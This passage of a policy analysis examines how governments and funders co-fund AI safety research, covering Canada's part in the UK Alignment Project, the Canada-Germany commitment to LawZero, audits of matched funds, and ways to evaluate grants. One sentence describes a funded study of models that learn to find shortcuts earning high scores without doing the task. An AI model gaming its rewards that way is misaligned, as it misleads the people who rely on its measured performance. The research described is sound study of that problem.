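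| Arrangement | Projects funded from the best nine | What C pays towards them | What C has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual pot | 7 | £1m | £2m |
| Mixed pot, with £1m from each state in the reserve | 8 | £2m | £1m |
| Mixed pot, with a £2m reserve from outside | 9 | £1m | £2m |
| Real pot | 9 | £3m | Nothing |

In AI safety, a foundation could provide the reserve, since it has no national researchers to favour. However, the foundation would then be paying £2 million while C kept £2 million already budgeted for research. The foundation could instead offer to pay for one of A's projects if C paid for the other. C would then lose £400,000 by the same calculation, instead of £800,000, and might accept that loss for the sake of a good relationship with A.

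A virtual pot can also help a young field, because if C spends its leftover money on its own weaker proposals, some of those researchers may write stronger ones for the next call. A state with no AI safety researchers can't easily check another country's claims about a model, so it may reasonably pay for some second-best work at home. It should do this through a separate training budget, so that reviewers don't have to overrate the proposals.

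### Canada and Australia in the Alignment Project

The Canadian part of the Alignment Project works like a virtual common pot. The Government of Canada (2025) announced in July that the Canadian AI Safety Institute would contribute $1 million through CIFAR. The announcement gave the project's £1 million limit on grants as $1.8 million, so the contribution is evidently in Canadian dollars. At that rate, it was worth about £550,000, or 2 percent of the project's £27 million.

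The institute, which Canada set up in November 2024, has two research channels. CIFAR runs the channel for projects that researchers propose, and the National Research Council of Canada leads projects that the government directs. CIFAR already paid Canadian academics, so Canada could use it to join a British programme.

Four Canadian researchers won grants, two at the AI institute Amii and two at the Vector Institute in Toronto. All four already hold CIFAR-supported research posts called Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, so they are established AI researchers, although some may be new to alignment.

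Amii (2026) described its two winners' work. Linglong Kong is studying models that pick up bad behaviour after developers train them for a particular goal, such as finding shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task. He will test whether a statistical method can correct this while the model continues to learn. Bei Jiang is studying failures so rare that ordinary tests miss them. To estimate how often large language models fail in this way, she will adapt statistical tools that other fields use for rare events.

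Each of the two Amii projects receives C$165,000 for one year, plus computing and other support, and can be extended for a second year. Each grant is worth about £90,000, a fifth of the Alignment Project's average award. Brooks gives C$165,000 a year as the maximum for each of the four projects. Four grants of that size would cost C$660,000 in the first year, leaving C$340,000 of the original C$1 million. That would extend only two projects at the full rate, so Canada would need about C$320,000 more to extend all four.

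Canada gained access to an international competition for a small sum, which was a good deal if AISI's reviewers improved its choice of projects. Canada also got fair return, since its contribution supported researchers at home. It is unclear whether the arrangement caused a ranking problem, because AISI has not published the ranking. AISI accepted applications from every country, so another funder could in principle have paid for a fifth Canadian proposal. British money without a nationality rule can thus serve the same purpose as the reserve in a mixed pot, although British taxpayers then bear more of the cost.

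Much less is known about Australia's part. Its AI Safety Institute joined the coalition in February 2026, and DSIT listed it as a supporter without giving an amount or saying whether the money was for Australian researchers. Australia was still setting up the institute three months later, when the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) published an overview of a new agreement with Britain.

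Under that agreement, a memorandum of understanding, the two countries aim to share information on AI risks and good testing practice, and to jointly research how to measure and manage those risks. They will also support an international network for AI measurement and evaluation. This cooperation may be worth more to Britain than a small cash payment, since two institutes can divide up the tests and compare results. But a memorandum usually records intentions without committing money, so it is not evidence of what Australia has paid into the Alignment Project.

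### C$300 million for one institution

Governments can also jointly fund a single organisation. On 16 September 2026, Canada and Germany announced up to C$300 million for LawZero, the Montréal non-profit that is developing Scientist AI and also won an Alignment Project grant. At the exchange rate in Canada's 2025 announcement, this is about £165 million, six times the Alignment Project's first round.

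Germany will pay half, about €100 million, according to the AFP report *Deutschland und Kanada wollen Entwicklung von KI "im Dienste des Menschen" vorantreiben*, published by Unternehmen-Heute. That leaves up to C$150 million for Canada, 150 times its contribution to the Alignment Project.

The deal followed months of preparation. In December 2025 the two countries had agreed to launch a Digital Alliance covering AI and digital sovereignty (Government of Canada, 2025, *Canada and Germany deepen their collaboration on advanced technologies*). In February, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said his government had signed a letter of intent to become a "meaningful backer" of LawZero (Hemmadi, 2026, *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*). LawZero could not yet say how much money it wanted, but it planned to grow to more than 200 staff.

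Fair return is built into this arrangement too. The German digital ministry told AFP that its share would support research and development at LawZero's new German site, and LawZero plans to open an office in Berlin. In Canada, LawZero will set up its own computing infrastructure with two Canadian companies, Hypertec and 5C (LawZero, 2026). Canada's half presumably pays for much of this.

Tying money to a site can leave some of it unspent, as in the virtual pot. If LawZero spent the whole German half on staff in Berlin, at C$250,000 each a year for five years, it would need to employ 120 people there. If it found only 80 good candidates, C$50 million would be left over, even if better candidates were available in Montréal. The governments could avoid this by letting LawZero move up to a third of each contribution between the two countries.

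LawZero's announcement does not specify whether the money is a grant or a loan, when the governments will pay it, or what LawZero has to do first. AFP used the German word *Förderung*, which in this context usually means a grant or subsidy, but a Canadian contribution could still be repayable, as some federal support for innovation is. LawZero will apparently buy computing with the money rather than receive donated computer time. "Up to" also means that either government could pay less, so a treasury official should not yet count the full C$300 million as research spending.

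LawZero has said it is a non-profit so that it is "insulated from market and government pressures", BetaKit reported. It has an independent board, chaired by Maria Eitel, who founded the Nike Foundation, and a Global Advisory Council. Members of the two bodies include the former prime ministers Jacinda Ardern and Stefan Löfven. LawZero's other backers include the Gates Foundation, Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and NVIDIA.

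These arrangements protect LawZero better from investors than from governments. A non-profit has no shareholders who can demand a profitable product, but it can still become dependent on whoever pays its salaries. LawZero reportedly started with US$30 million from donors, and the new commitment is roughly seven times as large. Officials could influence LawZero without a board seat by delaying the next payment.

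The two governments also want more than safety research. In LawZero's announcement, Solomon spoke of building AI "on Canadian terms", and his German counterpart, Karsten Wildberger, spoke of strengthening technological sovereignty. Those aims could conflict with the reason for sharing costs. A safety method helps every state only if LawZero publishes it, but a government that wants a national advantage may prefer to keep the best results in the country.

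The funding agreement could give LawZero the right to publish its safety findings, except for dangerous details. Both governments could pay a year in advance and give a year's notice before withdrawing. They could tie payments to practical steps, such as opening the Berlin office, but never to the research findings.

Solomon argued that no country could take on such a project alone. This is hard to accept as a claim about cost, because Coefficient Giving committed about £120 million to Resolution by itself, more than either government's half of the LawZero money. The risk that the research may fail is a stronger reason to share the cost. Scientist AI is one approach among many, and the same C$300 million would pay for about 1,800 years of work on projects like those in the Canadian stream, at C$165,000 a year.

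Small grants could not replace LawZero entirely, because building and testing a new kind of AI system needs a large permanent team and a lot of computing power. But a state that pays for one big institution should also keep some money for a competitive fund. If Canada set aside 5 percent of its half of the LawZero commitment, it would have C$7.5 million for other approaches, more than seven times what it gave the Alignment Project.

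## Publishing the accounts and measuring the results

Outsiders cannot yet check how much each funder of the Alignment Project or LawZero has paid, or how much of the money researchers have spent. A co-funded programme should publish these figures so that a legislator, a rejected applicant or a possible new partner can see them without a freedom-of-information request.

### A statement of who paid what

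The accounts should show how much each funder pledged in writing, how much the fund has received from it and how much of that the fund has spent. In a coordinated fund, a signed grant agreement can take the place of a receipt. Cash and in-kind contributions need separate columns.

Suppose a ministry launches an AI safety research fund and announces a total of £30 million. A year later, it could publish the following statement (all figures are hypothetical).

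| Funder (£m) | Announced | Counted twice | Credits at list price | Cash pledged | Cash received | Cash spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Research council | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Foundation | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| AI company | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Cloud company | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Another government | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 30 | 4 | 5 | 21 | 17 | 12 |

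The research council's £4 million came out of the ministry's £10 million, so the announcement counted it twice. The cloud company offered £5 million of credits, of which researchers have used £1 million at list price. The fund has yet to receive £4 million of the £21 million pledged in cash. It has spent £12 million, including £0.6 million on administration, so £11.4 million in cash has reached researchers.

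The double counting may be the only thing anyone did wrong in this example. The foundation may be paying in instalments, and a three-year fund should not have spent everything in its first year. But at the launch, the minister could claim that £10 million of public money had attracted £20 million from others. A year later, the fund has received £7 million of outside cash, or 70p for each public pound.

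A separate register should list every grant with its recipient, purpose, dates, amount and payer, and distinguish cash from computing credits. The UK AI Security Institute offered each Alignment Project team a package that could combine cash, computing credits and expert help, so two awards with the same total value could pay for very different numbers of staff. When NSF announced the first Safe Learning-Enabled Systems awards, it named the 11 projects and their universities but gave only the total funding. Individual NSF awards have public records, but readers have to find them one by one, and the records may not name the outside funder.

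The accounts should state fees in full, including whether the intermediary charges them once or every year. The fund should also publish the conflicts of interest that reviewers and advisers declared, and who recused themselves from which decision.

When funders choose projects separately from a shared ranking, the fund should publish how many recommended projects each funder declined and give the reasons in broad categories, such as scope, cost or conflict of interest. If a company declined six of 30 recommended projects, and five of the six would have tested its own models, readers could see the pattern. The fund should not name rejected teams without their consent, because a public refusal could hurt their chances elsewhere.

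Partners may object that their contributions are confidential. The government should settle this before the launch, when a funder that wants its name in the announcement has a reason to agree to disclosure.

### Matches that nobody checked

Published figures are useful only if someone has checked them. The British Cabinet Office learned this from the Grassroots Endowment Match Challenge Fund, which offered £50 million between 2008 and 2011 to match private donations for small community groups. The Cabinet Office appointed a public body, the Community Development Foundation (CDF), to run the scheme, and CDF appointed 56 local organisations to find donors and claim the match.

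Officials wanted new money, so they excluded gifts from charitable trusts that were already active, unless the local organisation kept evidence that the gift was additional to the trust's earlier support. In March 2011, the scheme's last month, the W O Street Charitable Foundation gave £1.3 million to three of the local organisations. The organisations claimed the match on the ground that the trust was "ineffective", a category that included trusts that made no grants or whose trustees took no interest. In 2009 the trust had given about £346,000 to 73 organisations.

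The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the matching of funds from the Grassroots Grants Programme* (2015) found no justification for the claim. It estimated that the government had matched these donations with about £753,000 of public money. It also noted that the trust would otherwise have given the money to other good causes, so B was about equal to C in the additionality formula.

CDF checked the arithmetic on claim forms, but its only standard check on eligibility was to audit a small sample. The local organisations had annual targets and could take a fee from each donation, which gave them a reason to interpret the rules loosely. The £753,000 is an estimate because the Manchester organisation received only 40 percent of what it had claimed, and its records did not show how it had divided the money among its donors.

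It was also unclear who was responsible. CDF became an independent charity in April 2011, two months before the local organisations submitted these claims, and later said the public body's contractual liabilities had not passed to it. The Cabinet Office still answered to Parliament for the money but had asked CDF for very little information. The department disputed the auditors' conclusion, arguing that poor records and unclear guidance made a definite answer impossible, but this defence is weak because the department had helped to write the guidance.

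The disputed match was less than 2 percent of the £42 million the scheme paid out. The auditors examined only one donor, so the case does not show how common such errors were.

The Cabinet Office added an eligibility checklist to the successor scheme and promised to keep better records. Other departments may not have learned the same lesson. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the culture department ran an £85 million match scheme and allocated money to three organisations without being sure they were eligible, according to Civil Society's *Officials ‘unsure’ some funders chosen to run Covid schemes were eligible* (2021). A checklist would help prevent this only if officials had to complete it before allocating money.

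American auditors found a larger gap at one of NSF's Engineering Research Centers, which have to attract support from industry. The centre reported $9.9 million of cash and in-kind support from companies over the four years to August 1998, but the auditors accepted only $3.8 million, according to the NSF Office of Inspector General's *Audits & Reviews*. For the rest, the centre had no supporting documents, had counted the same support twice, or had included payments that did not qualify, such as fellowships that companies paid directly to students. The auditors could confirm membership agreements with only nine of the 32 companies the centre listed as members.

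NSF considered industry support when it set the centre's funding each year, so an inflated figure could bring in more public money. The university disagreed with most of the findings and wanted to keep reporting the disputed $6 million. They disagreed partly about definitions, since a company that pays a student's fellowship does support research, even if the centre never receives the money.

The NSF Office of Inspector General also described audits of seven institutions that had promised to cover $12.9 million of their projects' costs. Three had accounting systems that did not identify these contributions. NSF had required one campus to contribute $2.5 million, and the auditors questioned about half of what it claimed, mostly because it had spent the money after the award expired.

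NSF agreed to review the research centres' data before each annual visit and to tighten its reporting rules. It later dropped nearly all its cost-sharing requirements, which also removed the need to track them, but the National Science Board's *Investing in the Future* (2009) does not cite the audits as a reason. The Board had trouble judging the policy's effects, partly because NSF's data came from a single line in each proposal's budget, which showed what universities had promised but not what they had paid.

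An AI safety fund with about 15 partners can check every contribution instead of a sample. Officials would need a bank record for cash and a usage log for credits. This would take about 30 days of staff time, at two working days for each partner. That is a small amount of work to avoid releasing several million pounds to match a contribution that does not exist.

### Results that nobody recorded

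The Newton Fund, a British aid programme for joint research with 17 middle-income countries, was not fully matched and had poor records of its results. It had a budget of £735 million for 2014 to 2021, and partner countries were supposed to match British spending. The Independent Commission for Aid Impact (ICAI), which scrutinises British aid, surveyed the organisations that ran the fund. ICAI's *The Newton Fund* reports that 76 percent of respondents in partner countries had never been able to provide the match they originally agreed.

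The Treasury first demanded an exact cash match but later accepted "equivalent effort", which could include in-kind contributions. ICAI found at least ten ways of matching in the eight countries it examined. This flexibility allowed some partnerships to continue, but it would make any total of partner contributions hard to interpret.

Five years after its launch, the fund still had no overall performance indicators, although some British partners, such as the Met Office, tracked their own results. The department in charge was developing overall indicators but did not expect to have them until the fund's final year, too late to improve most of the grants. ICAI also criticised the fund for spending nearly 90 percent of its money in British institutions, which is a serious fault in an aid programme but would not matter in most AI safety funds.

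The department was slow to respond. In July 2020 ICAI found inadequate progress on its concerns about where the money went and whether the fund put poverty reduction first. In a second follow-up in June 2021, ICAI found significant changes.

Domestic British research funding has similar gaps. The National Audit Office's *UK Research and Innovation* (2025) found that none of UKRI's formal objectives was specific, measurable or tied to a date. UKRI also lacked some data on about 15 percent of its grants. DSIT planned to publish measurable objectives in the summer of 2025, and UKRI expected a new grant-management system to be fully working during 2026.

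UKRI routinely commissions evaluations only of projects and programmes that are worth more than £20 million or are especially novel or contentious. AISI does not have to follow this rule. If it did, the £27 million Alignment Project would get an evaluation, but the £5 million Challenge Fund might not. A new kind of joint fund should be evaluated whatever its size, because its first round will influence how governments design the next. At 1 percent of spending, evaluating the Alignment Project would cost £270,000.

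Funders should appoint the evaluator before the first call opens. An evaluator appointed three years later may find that nobody kept the reviewers' scores or asked rejected applicants for permission to contact them. Funders also need objectives that don't require them to predict discoveries. For example, they could aim for half of the funded team leaders to be new to alignment research, and for 60 percent of those newcomers to still be working on it two years after their grants end.

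### Time, running costs and applicants' hours

Efficiency is easier to measure than scientific results. One measure is time to grant, which runs from the application deadline to the signed agreement. A fund should publish the median and the slowest tenth for each funder, because one partner's legal checks can delay a project that the other funders are ready to support.

The Alignment Project took about 23 weeks, counting to the announcement of its awards, instead of the planned eight to ten, though counting to the signing dates would be fairer. The date of the first payment matters too. The UK AI Security Institute planned to give winners a week to sign and to hold a first meeting within two weeks after that, and paying in arrears delays the money further.

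Administration as a share of spending is simple to calculate but easy to distort. The invented fund spent £0.6 million of its £12 million on administration, or 5 percent. If it counted the £5 million of credits as spending, the share would fall to about 3.5 percent, even though its running costs were the same. The share also falls if the fund leaves out the cost of civil servants and expert reviewers paid from other budgets.

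Annual fees can make a fund look cheaper than it is. The Manchester organisation in the Grassroots scheme charged the W O Street trust 3 percent to set up its endowment and 1.5 percent a year to manage it. Over ten years, those fees would total about 18 percent of the original sum if the balance stayed the same. A low share spent on administration can also reflect skipped checks. CDF saved work by not checking whether donations were eligible, and the government may have paid £753,000 that it did not owe.

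Applicants also bear costs that never appear in a fund's accounts. If each of the Alignment Project's 800 or so first-stage applications took 20 hours, and each of the 101 full ones another 100, the total comes to:

(800 × 20) + (101 × 100) = 26,100 hours

That is 435 hours for each of the 60 grants, or about 16 years of full-time work. At £50 an hour, this time would cost £1.3 million, nearly 5 percent of the £27 million. Unsuccessful teams would have spent 18,900 of those hours, although some could reuse their proposals elsewhere.

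The hours for each application are assumptions, and a fund could replace them with real figures by adding one question to its forms. The calculation still shows where to save time, since each extra hour on the first form adds 800 hours across all applicants, while an extra hour on the full application adds 101. The two-stage process already saves a great deal of time, because 800 full applications at 100 hours each would have taken 80,000 hours, or more than 1,300 for each grant.

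### Comparing winners with near misses

A fund that is fast and cheap to run may still pay for research that would have happened anyway. Comparing all the winners with all the rejected applicants does not show whether it did. Reviewers chose the winners because they looked more likely to succeed, so the winners would probably have done better even without the money.

A fairer test compares applicants just above the funding line with those just below it. If the budget covers 60 projects, the 58th and the 63rd are probably of similar quality, and the main difference between them is the grant. The evaluator follows both groups for several years and looks for a jump in results at the line. This only works if the fund keeps the original scores and sets the line by its budget, without moving it to include a favourite.

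Co-funding complicates the comparison because each funder may choose different projects from the ranking. Suppose 80 percent of the projects just above the line receive money, and 20 percent of those just below receive it from another partner. Three years later, 50 percent of the teams just above the line and 38 percent of those just below have produced a method that other researchers use. The success rates differ by 12 percentage points, but the shares of projects funded differ by only 60. Dividing 12 by 60 gives an estimate that a grant raises the chance of success by 20 percentage points. This estimate applies only to projects near the line, not to those the panel ranked highest.

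In *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, Jacob and Lefgren (2011) used the funding cutoff to estimate the effect of standard US National Institutes of Health grants, with data on applications from 1980 to 2000. Winning a grant of about $1.7 million led to only about one extra publication over the next five years, an increase of 7 percent. Jacob and Lefgren suggest that many rejected researchers found money elsewhere.

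The result is a warning for any fund that supports established researchers in a field with many funders. The comparison group often had grants too, so the result does not mean that $1.7 million buys only one paper. The evaluator of an AI safety fund should also count alignment work separately and ask independent experts to judge its quality. If an economist who is refused a grant writes just as many papers about auctions, a count of all publications would show no effect, even though the grant would have produced alignment research.

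Rejection can have lasting effects. *The Matthew Effect in Science Funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compared Dutch researchers who narrowly won or missed an early-career grant. Over the next eight years, the winners obtained more than twice as much research funding as the others, partly because the unsuccessful researchers applied for fewer grants afterwards. A fund that wants to bring people into a new field should therefore find out whether the applicants it narrowly rejects stay in the field.

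A lottery gives a cleaner comparison. With 101 full applications and money for 60, the panel could fund the best 40, reject the weakest 21 and draw lots among the remaining 40 for the last 20 grants. The 20 funded teams and the 20 unfunded ones in the lottery would then differ only by chance. The British Academy, which combines public and charitable money in its small research grants, began a trial in 2022 that draws lots among applications of sufficient quality.

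Ministers may find a lottery hard to defend, and a foundation may not want to pay for a project chosen by one. But reviewers often disagree about proposals in the middle of a ranking, so selection by rank also depends partly on chance. If a funder later supports a team that lost the draw, the evaluator can record this and adjust for it, as in the funding-line example.

The simplest method is to ask rejected teams what they did next. AISI could contact the 41 teams that wrote full applications but received no grant. If 15 of them had carried out much the same project with other money, this would suggest that a little over a third of comparable winners might have done the same without a grant. Teams that gave up are less likely to answer, so the evaluator should also search for papers and later grants by teams that don't reply. The fund can ask for consent to this follow-up on the application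 form.

### What 60 grants can show

Sixty grants are enough to measure a fund's efficiency, because the time to grant and running costs are known for every project. They are also enough to detect a very large effect, but not to detect a modest one reliably.

Suppose 30 of the 60 projects produce a useful result. If the evaluator treats them as a sample of what such a fund would support, the 95 percent confidence interval for the fund's true success rate is about 37 to 63 percent. Another fund with an observed success rate of 60 percent might be better or just luckier.

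Comparisons between groups are even less precise. In the lottery with 20 winners and 20 losers, the grants would have to raise the success rate by about 44 percentage points for the evaluator to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5 percent significance level. To detect a rise of 10 points, from 45 to 55 percent, the evaluator would need about 390 teams in each group, or about 20 rounds of a lottery that size.

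Breakthroughs are harder to study because they are rare. If each project has a 1 percent chance of producing one, the chance that 60 projects produce none is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55 percent. Even if a better fund chose projects with a 3 percent chance each, the chance of no breakthroughs would still be about 16 percent. A minister should therefore not close a programme because its first 60 grants yielded no breakthrough, or claim that one success proves the selection worked.

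If Britain, Canada, Australia and the United States recorded reviewers' scores and later results in the same way and pooled the data, they would have several hundred comparable cases much sooner than any of them could alone. Until then, officials will probably learn more from expert reviews of the final reports and interviews with applicants who narrowly missed funding than from a statistical test. In an interview, for example, they might learn that a team dropped its project because a funder took five months to decide.

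### Continuity as a result

Researchers who change fields need to know whether there will be money after their first grant, so a fund should report on its reliability. It could publish how much of its next three years' budget partners have committed in writing, how many partners have left and with how much notice, and whether each call for proposals opened on the announced date. It should also report changes in scope, because a fund that stays open can still leave some researchers without support, as the AI Safety Fund may have done when it narrowed its remit.

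Matching makes a programme less reliable if the public money depends on a partner paying its share. At 1:1, the programme loses £4 million when a partner withdraws £2 million. The Newton Fund ended its partnership with the state research council in Rio de Janeiro when a fiscal crisis left the state unable to pay its share. It also cancelled its partnership with Kazakhstan because the proposed funders there could not match the British contribution. In Mexico, British officials kept the work going after budget cuts by bringing in other public bodies, including the national health service. ICAI warned that this might have distorted Mexico's own priorities.

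A government can reduce this risk by promising to keep its share in place for a year after a partner leaves. Six months' notice protects grants that the fund has already signed, but the Alignment Project took nearly seven months from launch to awards. A partner that gives six months' notice just after a call opens could therefore leave before the winners sign. Partners should commit money for the whole round before it opens.

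Long commitments, however, make it harder for a funder to respond to new needs. The National Audit Office found that UKRI's multi-year grants left UKRI with less money for new government priorities. This matters in AI safety because a method that looks promising today may be useless on next year's models. A fund with £10 million a year could commit £8 million of next year's budget, £5 million of the following year's and £2 million of the third year's. Researchers could then plan ahead, and the fund could still respond to new problems.

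Ending a programme also does less harm if the funders have prepared for it. Suppose each of 60 projects employs one researcher at £70,000 a year. A reserve of £1.05 million, about 4 percent of £27 million, would cover three months' pay for all of them. The researchers could use those months to finish their work and find other jobs or grants.

When a funding round does not open as promised, as with the AI Security Institute's second Alignment Project call, applicants lose time even though nobody has lost a grant. If 200 of the 740 unsuccessful teams had each spent 20 hours revising a proposal, they would have lost 4,000 hours in total. A researcher who turned down other work to wait for the call would have lost more than those 20 hours.

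Funders can still announce rounds they hope to run if they say how firm the plans are. They could give a likely opening date and report that partners have signed agreements to provide £4 million of the £10 million the round needs. An economist with another offer could then decide whether to wait.
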